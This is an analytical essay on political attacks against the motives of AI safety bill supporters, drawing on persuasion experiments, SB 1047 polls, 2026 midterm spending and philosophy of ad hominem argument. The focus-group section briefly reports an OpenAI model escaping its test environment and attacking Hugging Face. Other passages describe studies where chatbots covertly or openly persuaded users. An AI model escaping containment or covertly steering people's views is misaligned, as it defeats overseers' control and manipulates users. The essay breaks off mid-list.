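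If voters react as the participants in the experiments did, accusing a bill's supporters of having a financial interest should work better than calling them doomers, which questions their judgment. But the participants had little except the scientist's word to judge by, whereas a voter can like the idea of making AI companies report dangerous incidents without trusting its supporters. A bill's supporters can also reply to an accusation, which the scientists in the experiments could not do.

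Other experiments have tested how people respond to learning who funded a political ad. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky reported in 2013 that people who saw an outside group's attack ad thought better of its target if they also learned about the group's donors. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found in 2015 that an ad from an unknown group was more persuasive than one from a candidate, but that disclosing the group's donors removed this advantage.

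These results apply most directly to the super PACs on both sides. Telling viewers that Andreessen Horowitz had helped pay for an ad against Alex Bores, or that Anthropic's money had helped pay for one supporting him, could have weakened the ad. The results are a less reliable guide to opinions about bills, because viewers of an ad from an unfamiliar group have little to judge besides its message and sponsor.

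In 1988, California voters faced five competing ballot measures on insurance. Arthur Lupia, a political scientist, surveyed 339 people as they left the polls. Those who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry wanted voted much like people who knew a lot. Lupia did not assign this knowledge at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the study suggests that voters use a measure's backers as a shortcut. The shortcut worked in 1988 because everyone knew what an insurance company was and could guess what it wanted, whereas not everyone knows what effective altruism is or can guess what its supporters want.

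DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested an attack on the political loyalties of a chatbot. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed the belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change the person's mind without making anything up. Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

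| Message before the conversation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| AI systems can be biased | No detectable difference from no message |
| ChatGPT may lean toward the party you oppose | Agreement fell by 0.93 points, 23% less than with no message |
| The same, with facts about Sam Altman's politics and a photo of him with a politician from that party | Agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less than with no message |

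The 95% confidence interval for the 28% figure runs from 16% to 40%, so the warning clearly made a difference. Adding Altman's donations or political statements may have had no effect, because the results for the two partisan warnings were so close. In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more rather than giving up on the conversation. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

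Opponents of an AI safety bill might take some encouragement from this, but the kind of warning mattered. Participants discounted the chatbot when they learned that it favored the other party, while a general caution about bias had no effect. Neither "doomer" nor "effective altruist" names a party, so Republicans might react more strongly to a claim that the bill's donors are Democrats. Even the strongest warning left 72% of the chatbot's effect intact. ChatGPT was also the only advocate participants heard, whereas unions, scientists and Elon Musk supported SB 1047.

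Researchers could adapt the design of another experiment to study bills. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants saw a general warning before talking to a chatbot, and others also learned the chatbot's specific motives. A study that replaced the chatbot with a bill, and the chatbot's motives with those of the bill's donors, would test whether a specific accusation has more effect than general suspicion.

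Any effect would probably be smaller outside a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) followed 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

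The experiment suggests that a message's effect depends on how much attention people pay to it. A survey makes people consider a message they might otherwise ignore, and most voters seldom think about AI safety bills. The comparison between a chatbot and television ads is loose, because the ads reach people who have not asked about the subject. Even so, if the word "doomer" cut support for a bill by five points in a survey, it would probably have a much smaller effect in a mailer.

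### Polls on SB 1047

In September 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which wanted stricter AI rules, wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who had accused effective altruists of shaping it. Critics had complained about AIPI's earlier polls, which showed strong support for the bill. The new poll surveyed 1,018 likely California voters online and had a margin of error of 3.5 points. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes the results.

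The first question in the institute's poll with Ball described the bill's safety protocols and audits, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue, then gave an argument from each side. Of those polled, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. In an earlier poll that the institute ran alone, 65% supported the bill as it then stood and 25% opposed it, according to AIPI's *Poll*. Working with Ball therefore made little difference to the overall result.

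The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, got a very different result when it polled people that August. It told respondents in the question that a new state agency would determine how companies could develop AI, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that jobs could leave the state. Only 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The claim about startups was misleading, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

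| Poll | What voters heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's own poll | The bill as it then stood | 65% | 25% |
| Joint poll, opening question | The bill's duties and an argument from each side | 62% | 25% |
| Joint poll, arguments | More arguments from each side | 54% | 28% |
| Joint poll, names | Prominent supporters and critics, with their arguments | 48% | 33% |
| Chamber of Commerce poll | A new agency, fines on startups and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |

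Voters supported SB 1047 by a margin of 40 points in the institute's poll and opposed it by 18 in the chamber's. Most had probably not formed a firm view of the bill and were reacting to what the question told them. The chamber chose to mention agencies, fines and jobs in its question rather than donors or doomers. It may have thought these arguments would lower support the most, or it may have chosen them because its members cared about them.

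Of the questions in these polls, the one that named supporters and critics came closest to testing how a bill's backers affect public opinion. It listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Musk, the *Los Angeles Times*, a large union and most of the legislature as supporters, and Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, academics, startups and investors as critics. Support was 14 points lower than in the opening question, and opposition was 8 points higher.

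Democratic support fell from 61% to 50% between the question on arguments and the question on names, while Republican support went from 46% to 47%. Pelosi and Breed are Democrats, so Democratic voters may have been following them. This would fit DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that people pay attention to a source's party. But the two questions also gave different arguments, and the institute did not randomly assign voters to hear the names, so the names may not explain the whole drop.

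The names on the list did not include Anthropic or any effective-altruist donor, such as Dustin Moskovitz. The poll shows that support for the bill could shift when voters heard who was on each side, but it does not show that support would have fallen if they had heard about Moskovitz.

The joint poll tested something close to the charge of regulatory capture. Its opening question presented the opponents' argument that SB 1047 could centralize power in the AI industry, particularly by harming open-source developers, and most voters still supported the bill. When asked to choose between two worries, 54% were more concerned about bad actors using AI and 31% about power concentrating in large technology companies and closed models.

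### Polls since 2025

Most Americans have continued to favor AI regulation during the attacks. GBH (2026) reported on a July 2026 poll in which 75% of Massachusetts voters strongly or somewhat supported a state bill that would require large developers to create safety frameworks. Anthropic sponsored the poll and had promoted the bill, so it had an interest in the result. Anthropic could have tested whether the capture charge changes voters' support by telling a random half of the respondents that an AI company was campaigning for the bill.

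Academic researchers with no stake in a bill have found similar support for AI safety policy in general. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented policies that varied randomly in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. A policy that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either other feature.

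The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable. Left-right ideology made no clear difference, and people who trusted technology companies were neither more nor less likely to want regulation. Support for regulation therefore does not seem to depend on trust in the companies, which gives some reason to doubt that the accusation of regulatory capture would sway many people. However, Lundgren and Tallberg varied the design of the rules and not who supported them, and someone who wants regulation in general can still dislike a bill that Anthropic helped write.

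Polls on preemption have also favored the states. In 2025, 59% of 1,022 voters opposed including a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the federal budget bill, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. Republicans opposed the ban by 50% to 31%. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found that Trump voters in Republican-leaning states were less likely to support candidates who favored preemption. Both organizations campaign for rules to protect children from AI, which may have influenced their questions.

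One preemption poll named the backers of a bill to stop states from regulating AI, rather than the backers of an AI safety bill. In December 2025 Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, described the bill to respondents, and Democrats split 57% to 30%. After it told them that the bill came mainly from "Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress", 71% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it and 14% wanted them to support it. The second question asked what party leaders should do, not what respondents thought of the bill, and everyone had already answered the first. The results are still what one would expect if party labels influence voters more than obscure donors do.

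### How many people have heard of effective altruism

The charge about effective-altruist donors is hard to use as a message to voters because hardly anyone knows what effective altruism is. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. While 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, the group estimated that only 1% to 2% really had. Survey respondents often claim to recognize unfamiliar terms, especially those made of two familiar words.

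*Pulse 2024*, the group's survey from the previous year, found that among the people who gave the clearest evidence of knowing about the movement, 51% viewed it positively and 38% negatively. These people made up less than 1% of adults, so the percentages come from very few respondents.

Both surveys took place before David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI, and long before the Pentagon posted about effective altruism in September 2026. Awareness of effective altruism has probably grown since then, and a larger share of those who know the term may have first heard it from the movement's opponents.

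An attack can also work without terms like "effective altruism". Voters can understand "billionaires paid for this bill" or "big tech wrote this bill" without explanation. But many people on both sides of the AI debate have billionaire backers, so these versions lose much of what made the charge distinctive. Terms like "effective altruism" are more useful for persuading legislators, journalists and political staff, who are more likely to know them.

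### Warnings from the heads of AI companies

The messaging firm Engagious gathered some evidence on whether voters believe the bills' most prominent supporters. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and August 2026. In dial tests, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened to it.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first-round script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with the story of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.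 The firm reported a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer dismissed talk of future dangers as fearmongering.

Conservatives may have doubted the company heads' motives, as Sacks and Ted Cruz did, disliked the three men for other reasons, or found the scenario far-fetched no matter who described it. Engagious did not test an attack on anyone's motives, so its results cannot show which explanation is right. They do suggest that supporters of AI safety bills lose little by citing incidents instead of famous names, and incidents are harder to attack by pointing to someone's investments.

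Participants in the first round supported all six policies the firm tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch" for companies to use in a crisis. If this is typical of voters, calling a bill's advocates doomers would do limited damage, because many people would support the bill for more ordinary reasons. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation", and some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself.

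Focus groups are small and are not designed to represent all voters. Engagious did not publish the number of participants or name a sponsor. It also changed other parts of its script between rounds, such as replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing, so the Hugging Face story may have had less effect than the firm said. The tests took place before Amodei, Altman and Musk all backed slower development in September. Conservatives then heard the same warnings along with President Trump's reply that the danger was a hoax.

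### What the money bought in the 2026 midterms

Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. What this spending can show about how voters respond to attacks on motives depends on how the groups used the money.

Leading the Future spent $37.6 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's spending tracker. About $8.2 million was spent opposing candidates, nearly all of it against Bores in the New York primary. The rest officially supported candidates. Supportive ads can still criticize an opponent, but Leading the Future mostly praised its own candidates in the other 49 races, so those races are a poor test of how attacks on supporters of AI safety bills affect voters.

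Public First spread its money less widely. By late October it had spent $23.3 million on 14 races, including $13.2 million to help Bores, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The network's funding had also given its opponents more to attack. In August the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) put Anthropic's contributions to the parent nonprofit at $40 million, twice what the company had announced early in the year. The nonprofit had raised $80 million by June.

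A group can make its record look better by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modeled itself, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Stan reported that Leading the Future also put most of the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election into safe seats. Victories in those seats may help Leading the Future gain access to members of Congress, but they are not evidence that its ads changed votes.

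The competitive seats are more informative. White's tracker counts a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, rated it a toss-up or leaning toward one party in late October. The following table gives results from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, for the competitive races that news organizations had called by November 4 and in which one of the two main networks had spent money.

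| Race | Spending by AI groups | Republican's result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future spent about $5 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against her | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Lost |
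| Alabama 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Won |

Public First got the result it wanted in two of its three races and Leading the Future in neither of its two. The candidates' parties explain these results better than voter support for AI safety does. Republicans lost four of the five races, whether an AI group had supported or opposed them. Marques, whom Public First supported, lost in a district redrawn to favor his party.

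The same is true of four Senate races, in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, where a conservative AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republicans who lost. The Kansas ad praised AI and accused left-wing politicians, including Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, of wanting to control it "for their benefit". The ad attacked motives in a competitive race, but the group spent only $81,000 in Kansas, far too little to explain a Senate result.

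The Republicans who lost despite the AI networks' support were part of a much wider defeat. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and other wealthy donors also did badly. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reported that Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. The crypto industry spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

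AI mattered in some campaigns, mainly because of data centers. Stan reported that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and ran ads that presented Graham as Trump's puppet, more interested in his data center than in the cost of living. This attack on motives targeted the candidate the industry supported. It may have helped Andrews, but the ads also tied Graham to an unpopular president and to high prices.

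Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication had favored faster adoption of AI. If most of the Republicans who kept their seats also favored faster adoption, that position would not distinguish the losers from the winners. Newsweek also found that the parties' average positions on AI safety were close, and that data centers were the only AI issue on which party predicted a member's stance. Voters who punished Republicans over data centers were not necessarily expressing a view about safety frameworks or incident reports.

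Even many more election results could not isolate the effect of calling someone a doomer. Super PACs choose their races, often because polls suggest that a candidate is strong or vulnerable, so the places that see an ad differ from those that do not. Each campaign also runs many messages at once, its opponents answer them, and voters care about other things. In the same month, a voter might hear that a candidate is a tool of Anthropic, once worked for Palantir and will raise taxes, and it would be hard to tell from the vote which of these claims mattered.

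The super PACs could find out more about how these attacks affect voters by mailing different messages to randomly chosen households and surveying those households before the election. Campaigns often run tests like this, but they have little reason to publish the results while they might still use the same messages against the next candidate.

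## When a supporter's motives are evidence about a bill

Experiments on voters can show whether an attack on motives persuades people, but not whether it should. A legislator who learns that a bill's sponsor could profit from it has to decide how much less to trust the sponsor and whether to think less of the bill too.

### Kinds of personal attack

An ad hominem argument (Latin for "to the person") answers a claim by criticizing whoever made it. Introductory logic books usually call this a fallacy, an argument that may sound convincing but does not support its conclusion. The philosopher Douglas Walton thought this was too simple. He wrote in *Personal attack in argumentation* (2008) that questions about a person's character or motives are sometimes "legitimate and relevant to the issue", although he also thought personal attacks were dangerous.

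The abusive ad hominem attacks someone's character, honesty or judgment, as calling an advocate a "doomer" usually does. Such attacks are often reasonable in court, where a lawyer may show that a witness has lied before. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, suggests asking whether evidence supports the accusation, whether character matters to the discussion, and whether the critic wants to reject the argument outright or only to give the person's word less weight. An advocate's judgment matters if the advocate asks legislators to accept a forecast of catastrophe, but not if the advocate points out that SB 53 requires incident reports, which anyone can look up.

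A circumstantial ad hominem points to a conflict between what people say and what they do. In one of Walton's examples, a parent who smokes tells a child not to. The child has some reason to doubt the parent's sincerity, but the smoking doesn't weaken the parent's evidence about lung disease. Critics of Dario Amodei make the same kind of argument when they ask why someone who fears advanced AI is building it. His conduct may be a reason to doubt that he is afraid, but not a reason to think AI is safe.

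A charge of bias claims that someone has a personal interest in a position. Examples are the accusations that Anthropic would profit from a bill and that an advocate depends on a donor's grants. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) describe Wilma, who argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated, and Bob, who points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton consider Bob's point reasonable, particularly if Wilma had not mentioned her seat on the board, but they warn that people easily treat it as a decisive refutation. Wilma might still be right, and could reply by citing an independent investigation.

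Wilma would also have trouble if she said that acid rain was a serious problem, because critics could call her a hypocrite for helping to run a coal company. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma. AI companies face a version of it, since critics can call their support for a bill regulatory capture and their opposition greed. A critic who would call a company selfish whichever side it took has learned nothing from its position on the bill. The two philosophers would let critics point out a speaker's interest but also give the speaker a real chance to answer.

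Poisoning the well means accusing someone of bias so extreme that nothing they say could ever deserve trust. Walton's *Poisoning the Well* (2006) analyzes it as a tactic for silencing an opponent. Marc Andreessen came close to poisoning the well when he wrote that anyone with a salary or grant for fostering "AI panic" was probably a bootlegger. Few people can study a subject full time without pay, so dismissing people because they are paid would exclude most of the experts who think AI is dangerous.

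A person's background can also be a source of knowledge. In *Poisoning the Well and Epistemic Privilege*, the philosopher Ben Kotzee uses a debate about affirmative action on a South African campus to ask when a speaker's background is a legitimate issue. People who have experienced disadvantage may know things about it that others do not. Similarly, an employee of an AI company has a financial interest in it and may also know more than outsiders about what its models can do.

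The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive doesn't show that her position is wrong. If the position had instead cost her campaign contributions, people might admire her courage, but that wouldn't show that she was right either. Opponents of AI safety bills commit this fallacy if they reject an idea only because they can trace it to an effective altruist blog or a grant from Sam Bankman-Fried.

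Philosophers disagree about whether to call any of these arguments fallacies. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, rejects the label entirely. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, thinks doubting an opponent's good faith is not a logical mistake if the doubt is provisional. Both views are compatible with Walton's distinction between giving someone's word less weight and rejecting their claim.

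### How much an endorsement should count

Probability theory offers a way to work out how much less weight to give. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence, to arguments from more and less reliable people. For an endorsement, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that the bill is good, after the endorsement = odds before × (chance of the endorsement if the bill is good ÷ chance of the endorsement if the bill is bad)

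The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. The endorsement is evidence for the bill if the ratio is above one, evidence against it if the ratio is below one, and not evidence either way if the ratio is exactly one.

Suppose a legislator who knows nothing about a bill gives it even odds of being "good", meaning that it would do the public more good than harm. The table shows what odds the legislator should give the bill after an endorsement from one of three invented endorsers.

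| Endorser | Good bills it backs | Bad bills it backs | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the bill is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Backs almost everything | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Prefers bad bills | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 33% |

In a hypothetical set of 100 good bills and 100 bad ones, the reliable endorser backs 80 good bills and 20 bad ones, so 80% of the bills it backs are good. The endorser that backs almost everything supports 90 good bills and 80 bad ones, so about 53% of the bills it backs are good. The endorser that prefers bad bills supports 30 good ones and 60 bad ones, so only a third of the bills it backs are good.

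Suppose the legislator believed an endorser was reliable, and an opponent then shows that it would have backed almost any bill of this kind. The chance that the bill is good falls from 80% to 53%, close to the 50% the legislator started with. The opponent has shown that the endorsement is very weak evidence for the bill, but has given almost no reason to think the bill is bad.

To bring the chance down to 33%, the opponent would have to show that the endorser backs bad bills more often than good ones. This can happen if the endorser's interests are opposed to the public's. For example, a company might support only bills that keep its competitors out of the market, and these might be bad bills for that reason. But a company can gain from a bill that also helps the public, so showing that it would gain is not enough.

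Klement thinks that "anti-reliable" sources, which are wrong more often than they are right, are rare. Most unreliable ways of forming beliefs are haphazard, and even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two mathematical models of unreliable sources. In one, the least reliable source possible is no better than a coin flip, so people should ignore it. In the other, a source can be so bad that people should believe the opposite of what it says, as they might with a used-car dealer who recommends one car over another. Critics who treat Anthropic's support as a reason to oppose a bill assume that people should believe the opposite of what the company says, but often have evidence only that people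 should ignore it.

Collins and colleagues also found that people trust a source less after hearing it make an unexpected claim. This is sensible, since someone who says the earth is flat is probably not a good source on other subjects. But it can lead people to count the same evidence twice. An opponent who thinks a bill is obviously bad may conclude that its supporters have bad motives, and then cite those motives as another reason to oppose it. In computer simulations that the paper describes, groups whose members could treat each other's claims as evidence for the opposite tended to split into extreme camps.

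### Several endorsements from one source of money

Shared funding matters most when a bill has many endorsements. If two reliable endorsers judge a bill independently and both support it, the legislator should multiply the odds by four twice, giving 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second endorser always copies the first, its support adds no evidence and the chance stays at 80%.

When several groups share a donor, the donor probably chose them partly for views they already held. Five groups that Open Philanthropy funds therefore usually count as more than one independent opinion but fewer than five, and the same is true of five that rely on Andreessen Horowitz.

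### What reading the bill changes

The legislator in these examples knew nothing about the bill except who supported it. Suppose another legislator has read the bill, asked experts about it and concluded that it has a 95% chance of being good. Support from the endorser that prefers bad bills should lower this to about 90%, a drop of less than five points, compared with 17 points for the uninformed legislator.

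A careful reader may not need to make even that small change. If a company supports a bill because one clause would hurt its rivals, a legislator who has found the clause and considered its effects has already taken that problem into account. One who has looked hard for such a clause and found none has good reason to doubt the accusation. John D. Cook similarly argues in *Bad logic, but good statistics* that a source's reputation is a reasonable basis for a first guess, which people should then update with data.

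Supporters' motives still matter when reading the bill can't answer a question. A bill can require tests for dangerous abilities, but nobody can tell from its wording how soon AI models will have those abilities. Legislators have to rely on forecasts, often from people with a financial or ideological interest in the answer. The best response is to find forecasters with different interests and check how their earlier predictions turned out.

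Interested parties may also mislead legislators by leaving things out. A company could accurately describe three reassuring safety tests and not mention a fourth that went badly. Reading the bill would not reveal this, but a legislator who knew of the company's interest would have a reason to ask for the results of any other tests.

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used AI models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. In comments of the same length, businesses offered less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This gives little support to the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information. However, the researchers counted sources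 without judging their quality, and they could not cover private meetings.

The paper also cites research on tobacco regulation, where opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on studies that had not been peer-reviewed or that involved conflicts of interest. This is a good use of information about motives, because regulators can use it to decide which studies to check first. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues also cite, argues that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. By that standard, Anthropic's satisfaction with SB 53 does not prove that the company captured California's legislature.

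Vague wording is another reason to consider motives. Under SB 1047, courts and officials would have had to decide which models posed an "unreasonable risk". The bill's sponsors could have argued for a strict interpretation and AI companies for a lenient one. Legislators worried about either group could have asked for a more precise definition.

Some bills also let officials decide when to act. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model, so its effects would depend partly on who held that office and who could influence the Secretary. The officials' motives matter here at least as much as the supporters'. An administration could use the power to punish a company it disliked, or decline to use it against a company it was friendly with.

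Supporters may also have plans for later laws, such as the ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute wants. Such a plan would give a legislator reason to reject a reporting law only if the law made the ban more likely and the legislator thought the ban was a bad idea.

### California's insurance measures

Few voters will read a bill, so information about its supporters may be the best evidence they have. For example, it could have helped voters judge the five insurance measures on California's 1988 ballot. The Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll* (1988) lists the sponsors. The insurance industry proposed Proposition 104, on no-fault insurance, and Proposition 106, which would have limited trial lawyers' fees. Trial lawyers sponsored Proposition 100, an assemblymember and an insurance executive sponsored Proposition 101, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed Proposition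 103.

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) compared voters who knew the insurance industry's position with voters who did not. On Nader's ballot measure, poorly informed voters who knew it differed from well-informed voters by less than one percentage point, while those who did not know it differed by 49 points. The survey's scoring exaggerated this contrast by giving people credit for some questions they left blank. With stricter scoring, the differences are about 3 points and 36 points, so knowing what the insurers wanted still seems to have helped.

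The insurers' campaign cost $60 million, more than any earlier campaign in the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103* (1988). Voters still rejected both of the industry's measures and narrowly approved Nader's.

This shortcut worked partly because most voters were insurance customers, and what helped the insurers might raise voters' premiums. So the insurers were something like the endorser that prefers bad bills, at least from a driver's point of view.

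Knowing that an AI company supports a bill is less helpful to a voter. The leading AI companies took different sides on SB 1047, and a voter cannot easily guess which safety rules would raise a company's profits or whether the public would lose as a result. To use the 1988 shortcut, a voter would need to know both the company's position and how the bill would affect its business.

The shortcut also depends on voters knowing who is behind a message. In 1988 the insurance industry funded organizations that looked as if they represented consumers. A voter who took cues from one of them could have supported the insurers by mistake. The same problem arises if an influencer does not disclose that an industry group is paying for a video about AI, or an advocacy group does not name its donors.

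### Support against one's own interest

Support for a bill is usually better evidence that the bill is good when it comes from someone with a reason to oppose it than when it comes from someone who would gain from it. For example, an investor might oppose 95% of good AI bills and 99% of bad ones because nearly all of them would cost the investor money. If a bill has a 50% chance of being good, the investor's opposition should lower that chance only to 49%. But the investor supports 5% of good bills and 1% of bad ones, so a good bill is five times as likely to get the investor's support, and that support should raise the chance to 83%.

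Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 is a possible example, since the bill would have applied to his company xAI. Before giving Musk's support much weight, a legislator should check that the bill went against his interests. Musk was in a dispute with OpenAI and may have expected the bill to cause more trouble for OpenAI than for xAI. A real sacrifice makes selfishness a less likely explanation for a person's position, but the person can still be mistaken, as Klement's example of the politician shows.

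### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The dispute over Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan is a good test of this reasoning because he had a clear financial interest and then gave it up. Gray Swan launched publicly on July 16, 2024, while the political arm of his Center for AI Safety was sponsoring SB 1047.

Three days later, Sanjana Friedman reported in Pirate Wires (2024) that Hendrycks could have a significant conflict of interest. Gray Swan offered tools that seemed well suited to providing the auditing data the bill would require. If the bill became law, AI companies might have to buy such tools, and Hendrycks might profit.

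Gray Swan (2024) replied on July 25, taking no position on SB 1047 and saying that it was not an auditing company and would not become one. It announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would continue as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, praised him as incorruptible. Hendrycks told TIME that he held no equity in xAI, where he was Musk's safety adviser, and that he took a salary of $1 a year.

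Friedman's article was fair evidence about the bill's yearly audits. Hendrycks might have favored them whether or not they were worth the cost, so legislators had good reason to discount his opinion of them. Gray Swan had only just launched, so many legislators probably had not known about his stake in it when the state senate first voted in May. But the company had no obvious way to profit from the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, so his stake was little reason to doubt his views on that requirement.

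The audit requirement was easy to examine. Legislators could have asked independent experts whether audits would make AI safer, or amended the bill to stop its sponsors from selling audits. Either step would have dealt with the conflict of interest without anyone having to judge Hendrycks's motives.

Giving up the stake was good evidence that money was not his main reason for supporting the bill. Someone who mainly wanted to profit would more likely have kept the shares and stopped campaigning. Giving up the stake was not evidence that he was right about audits or AI risk, and he had still had a financial interest while his group was helping to develop the bill. It also did not remove his strong beliefs about extinction or the professional reputation tied to them.

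Critics who had objected only to the money should have been satisfied from then on. Fortune (2024) recounted the conflict of interest that November, after the veto, and included his promise to divest. An account that was accurate about July 18 but left out the promise would have misled readers about the situation in August, when the legislature passed the bill.

### Donors and investors

Donors such as Dustin Moskovitz are unlikely to make money from their grants to AI safety groups. This removes one reason they might support a bad bill, but strong beliefs can also lead people to support one. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might back almost any bill that would slow it down, including one that would do more harm than good. A donor like that would be sincere, but their support would be weak evidence that a bill is good.

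One way to assess the judgment of the donors' groups is to look at which bills they have rejected. Several AI safety groups criticized the House draft of June 2026 and Anthropic's leaked bill, so they do not endorse every bill described as a safety bill. But they mostly complained that these bills were too weak or would override state laws. It would be better evidence of good judgment if a group had opposed a strict bill because its costs were too high.

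Some evidence for AI risk comes from people with neither a company nor a grant to protect. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and many others without technology executives' possible self-interest also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. The executives' financial motives do not explain why these other people signed, though they could all be wrong.

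The investors who fund the opposition have a more direct financial interest. Andreessen Horowitz could lose money if safety rules raised costs for companies it owns shares in, so it would probably oppose many good bills as well as bad ones. Legislators should therefore treat its opposition much as they treat support from a group that backs everything. The firm's arguments may still be right, and legislators could check many of them against the bill.

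Checking a bill's text can also expose false claims about it. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that some venture capital firms spread a rumor in 2024 that SB 1047 would send startup founders to jail. The rumor may have come from an early provision that would have made it perjury to lie to the state about a covered model. That provision would not have affected honest founders, or those whose companies were too small for the bill to cover. Legislators who discovered this had a better reason to distrust the firms' other claims about the bill than the firms' investments alone.

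### Four tests for an attack on motives

These examples suggest four questions to ask about any attack on the motives of a bill's supporters or opponents.

1. **Is the link true?** Hendrycks did co-found Gray Swan. By contrast, reporters found no evidence for the claim that ICE ran on Alex Bores's technology. Critics should also say when a link has ended.
2. **Is it relevant to the point in dispute?** Hendrycks's stake was relevant to whether audits were worth their cost. FTX's grants to his center in 2022 were not, because a bankrupt exchange could not gain from audits two years later.
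3. **Does the speaker apply it to both sides?** Someone who discounted Hendrycks's views because of Gray Swan should also have discounted Fei-Fei Li's because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup. Supporters of the bill who criticized Li's investor had the same obligation to mention Gray Swan.
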